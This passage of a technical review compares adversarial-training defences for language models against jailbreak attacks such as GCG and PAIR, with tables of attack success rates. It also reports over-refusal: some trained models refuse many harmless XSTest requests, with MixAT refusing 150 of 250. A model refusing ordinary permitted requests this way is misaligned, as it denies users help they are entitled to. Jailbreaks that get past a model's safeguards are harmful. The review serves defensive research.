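In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed hidden states, the activations passed between layers, instead of embeddings. They reasoned that hidden states represent more abstract concepts. Their latent adversarial training (LAT) uses PGD to perturb the hidden states at four layers. They chose a separate Euclidean budget for each layer by trial in each experiment. The loss again has one part for perturbed harmful requests and one for unperturbed ordinary requests.

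Combining latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding perturbations on Llama-3-8B reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9% and of PAIR attacks from 8.9% to 3.3%. With refusal training without perturbations, the rates were 3.9% and 14.3%. The model trained with perturbations still complied with 99.8% of benign requests, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Its training took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, compared with more than 6,000 times as many for R2D2.

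These success rates depend heavily on the automatic grader that decides whether an answer is harmful. For PAIR on the original Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 8.9% with one grader and 54.0% with another, although the training methods ranked similarly under both. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that LAT is hard to tune and that its results depend on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

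*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) replaces the gradient search with a perturbation that suppresses the internal features associated with refusal, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

### Retests with more attacks

*MixAT* (2025) tested CAT and LAT against a wider set of attacks. It counts a harmful request as a failure if any of seven tests succeeds, including simply asking directly. This is the same strict rule that AutoAttack applies to images. The paper also measured wrongful refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal them. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

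| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any of seven tests | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT, retrained | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrased requests only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

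CAT gave good protection against GCG and none against PAIR, so at least one test still succeeded on most harmful requests. Poor retraining is unlikely to be the reason, because the retrained Zephyr-7B model performed about as well as the released CAT version, with success rates of 67.5% and 70.0% by the same measure. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better, at 92.5% and 82.5%. LAT did better on Llama-3-8B, but the public code did not reproduce the released model's robustness.

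Conversely, training only on paraphrased text protected well against rewording but gave no protection against GCG. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as improving robustness to the types of attack used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that score texts, such as search rankers. Training them on neither embedding perturbations nor token-level attacks reliably helped against inserted content.

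MixAT's own method perturbs the embeddings of paraphrased requests, so each search starts from real text that is already adversarial. It was by far the most robust method in the table, but it refused 150 of the 250 harmless XSTest requests. The paraphrases had to be regenerated as the model changed during training. Generating all the attacks once, on the original model, raised the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%. Szegedy and co-authors had run into the same problem with images in 2013.

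The table also shows that the reported rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on the questions. The released LAT model answered all 40 simple harmless requests but refused more than a third of XSTest. R2D2 did worse, answering only 30% of the simple requests when *MixAT* tested it on Zephyr-7B.

These retests come from researchers proposing a competing method, and they cover only 40 harmful requests. But the original CAT results already showed the weakness against PAIR.

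### Successors in 2026

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept CAT's attack, budget and number of steps but gave more weight to the harmful requests with the highest loss. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four test attacks from 10.00% to 5.62%. On Llama-3-8B, one version lowered it from 6.25% to zero, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Another version reached 4.50% with little loss of usefulness. The four test attacks did not include PAIR or any other attack in which a language model rewrites the request, and CAT does worst against attacks of that kind. In *MixAT*'s results for CAT on Llama-3-8B, the same four attacks average 3.1%, while the full set of attacks succeeds on 82.5% of requests.

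A theoretical account of why embedding perturbations should help against text comes from Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its input. For an attacker who alters the input itself, they proved an upper bound on the error whose main term is proportional to

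Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and ε is the training budget. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε lowers the bound. But because ε enters as a fourth power, a budget of 0.05 adds only about 0.000006 to the denominator. At the budgets used in practice, the bound hardly changes unless the smallest singular value is also tiny. It is also only an upper bound, so lowering it need not lower the actual error.

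Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with CAT at a budget of 0.05. PAIR's success rate on their Llama 3 model fell from 41.8% to 5.0%, a much better result than *MixAT* reported. But the model's answers also got worse. A grader preferred them to those of a fixed reference model 86.0% of the time before CAT and only 45.7% of the time afterwards. For Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Some of the measured robustness may therefore be due to the models becoming worse at answering any question.

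Their own variant adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values. It raised the preference rate for Vicuna-7B from 36.7% to 65.1% and made the model slightly less robust, but it lowered the rate for the Llama 3 model from 45.7% to 29.7%. The variant also cuts the weight of the perturbed term from 0.5 to 0.1, so part of the gain may come from the larger share of clean loss rather than the new penalty.

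Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that CAT's training data covers too little of the language. In their view, CAT searches well around each harmful request it trains on, but with only a few hundred or thousand requests, a simple natural rewording can fall outside all the searched regions. They used a second language model to generate varied harmful requests, kept 1,600 and applied CAT to these, limiting the perturbation only by the number of steps. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

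### Masking and collapse

If Hu and colleagues are right, language models fail mainly for a different reason than FGSM-trained image networks, which failed on adversarial examples inside the perturbation budget used in training. A reworded request may lie far outside that budget, so a language model can fail on it even if training always found the worst perturbation within the budget.

On the CAT-trained Llama-3-8B, PAIR, which does not use gradients, succeeded on 70.0% of requests, while the gradient-guided GCG succeeded on only 7.5%. In an image classifier, such a gap between attacks with the same perturbation budget would be a warning sign of gradient masking. It is weaker evidence here because the two attacks search different sets of texts, and PAIR was already stronger against the original model.

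Xhonneux and colleagues made one direct check for masked gradients. They ran an embedding attack with no limit on the perturbation, and it drove the loss for the harmful answer to zero on all their models, which they took as evidence against masking. The check rules out a gradient that is useless everywhere, but some FGSM-trained image networks with no robustness pass it too. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. All the models compared were versions of Gemma-2B, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would give with four models.

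There is even less evidence on catastrophic overfitting. Xhonneux and colleagues trained one model, Gemma-2B, with CAPO, using a single attack step equal in size to the perturbation budget. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points from the original 70%, slightly more than with ten steps, and MMLU fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. They called the experiment preliminary and tested the model only with GCG. A proper check for collapse would be to run a ten-step embedding attack on the one-step model repeatedly during training. The 2016 text classifier doesn't settle the question either, because Miyato and colleagues tracked its adversarial loss with the same one-step perturbation they used in training.
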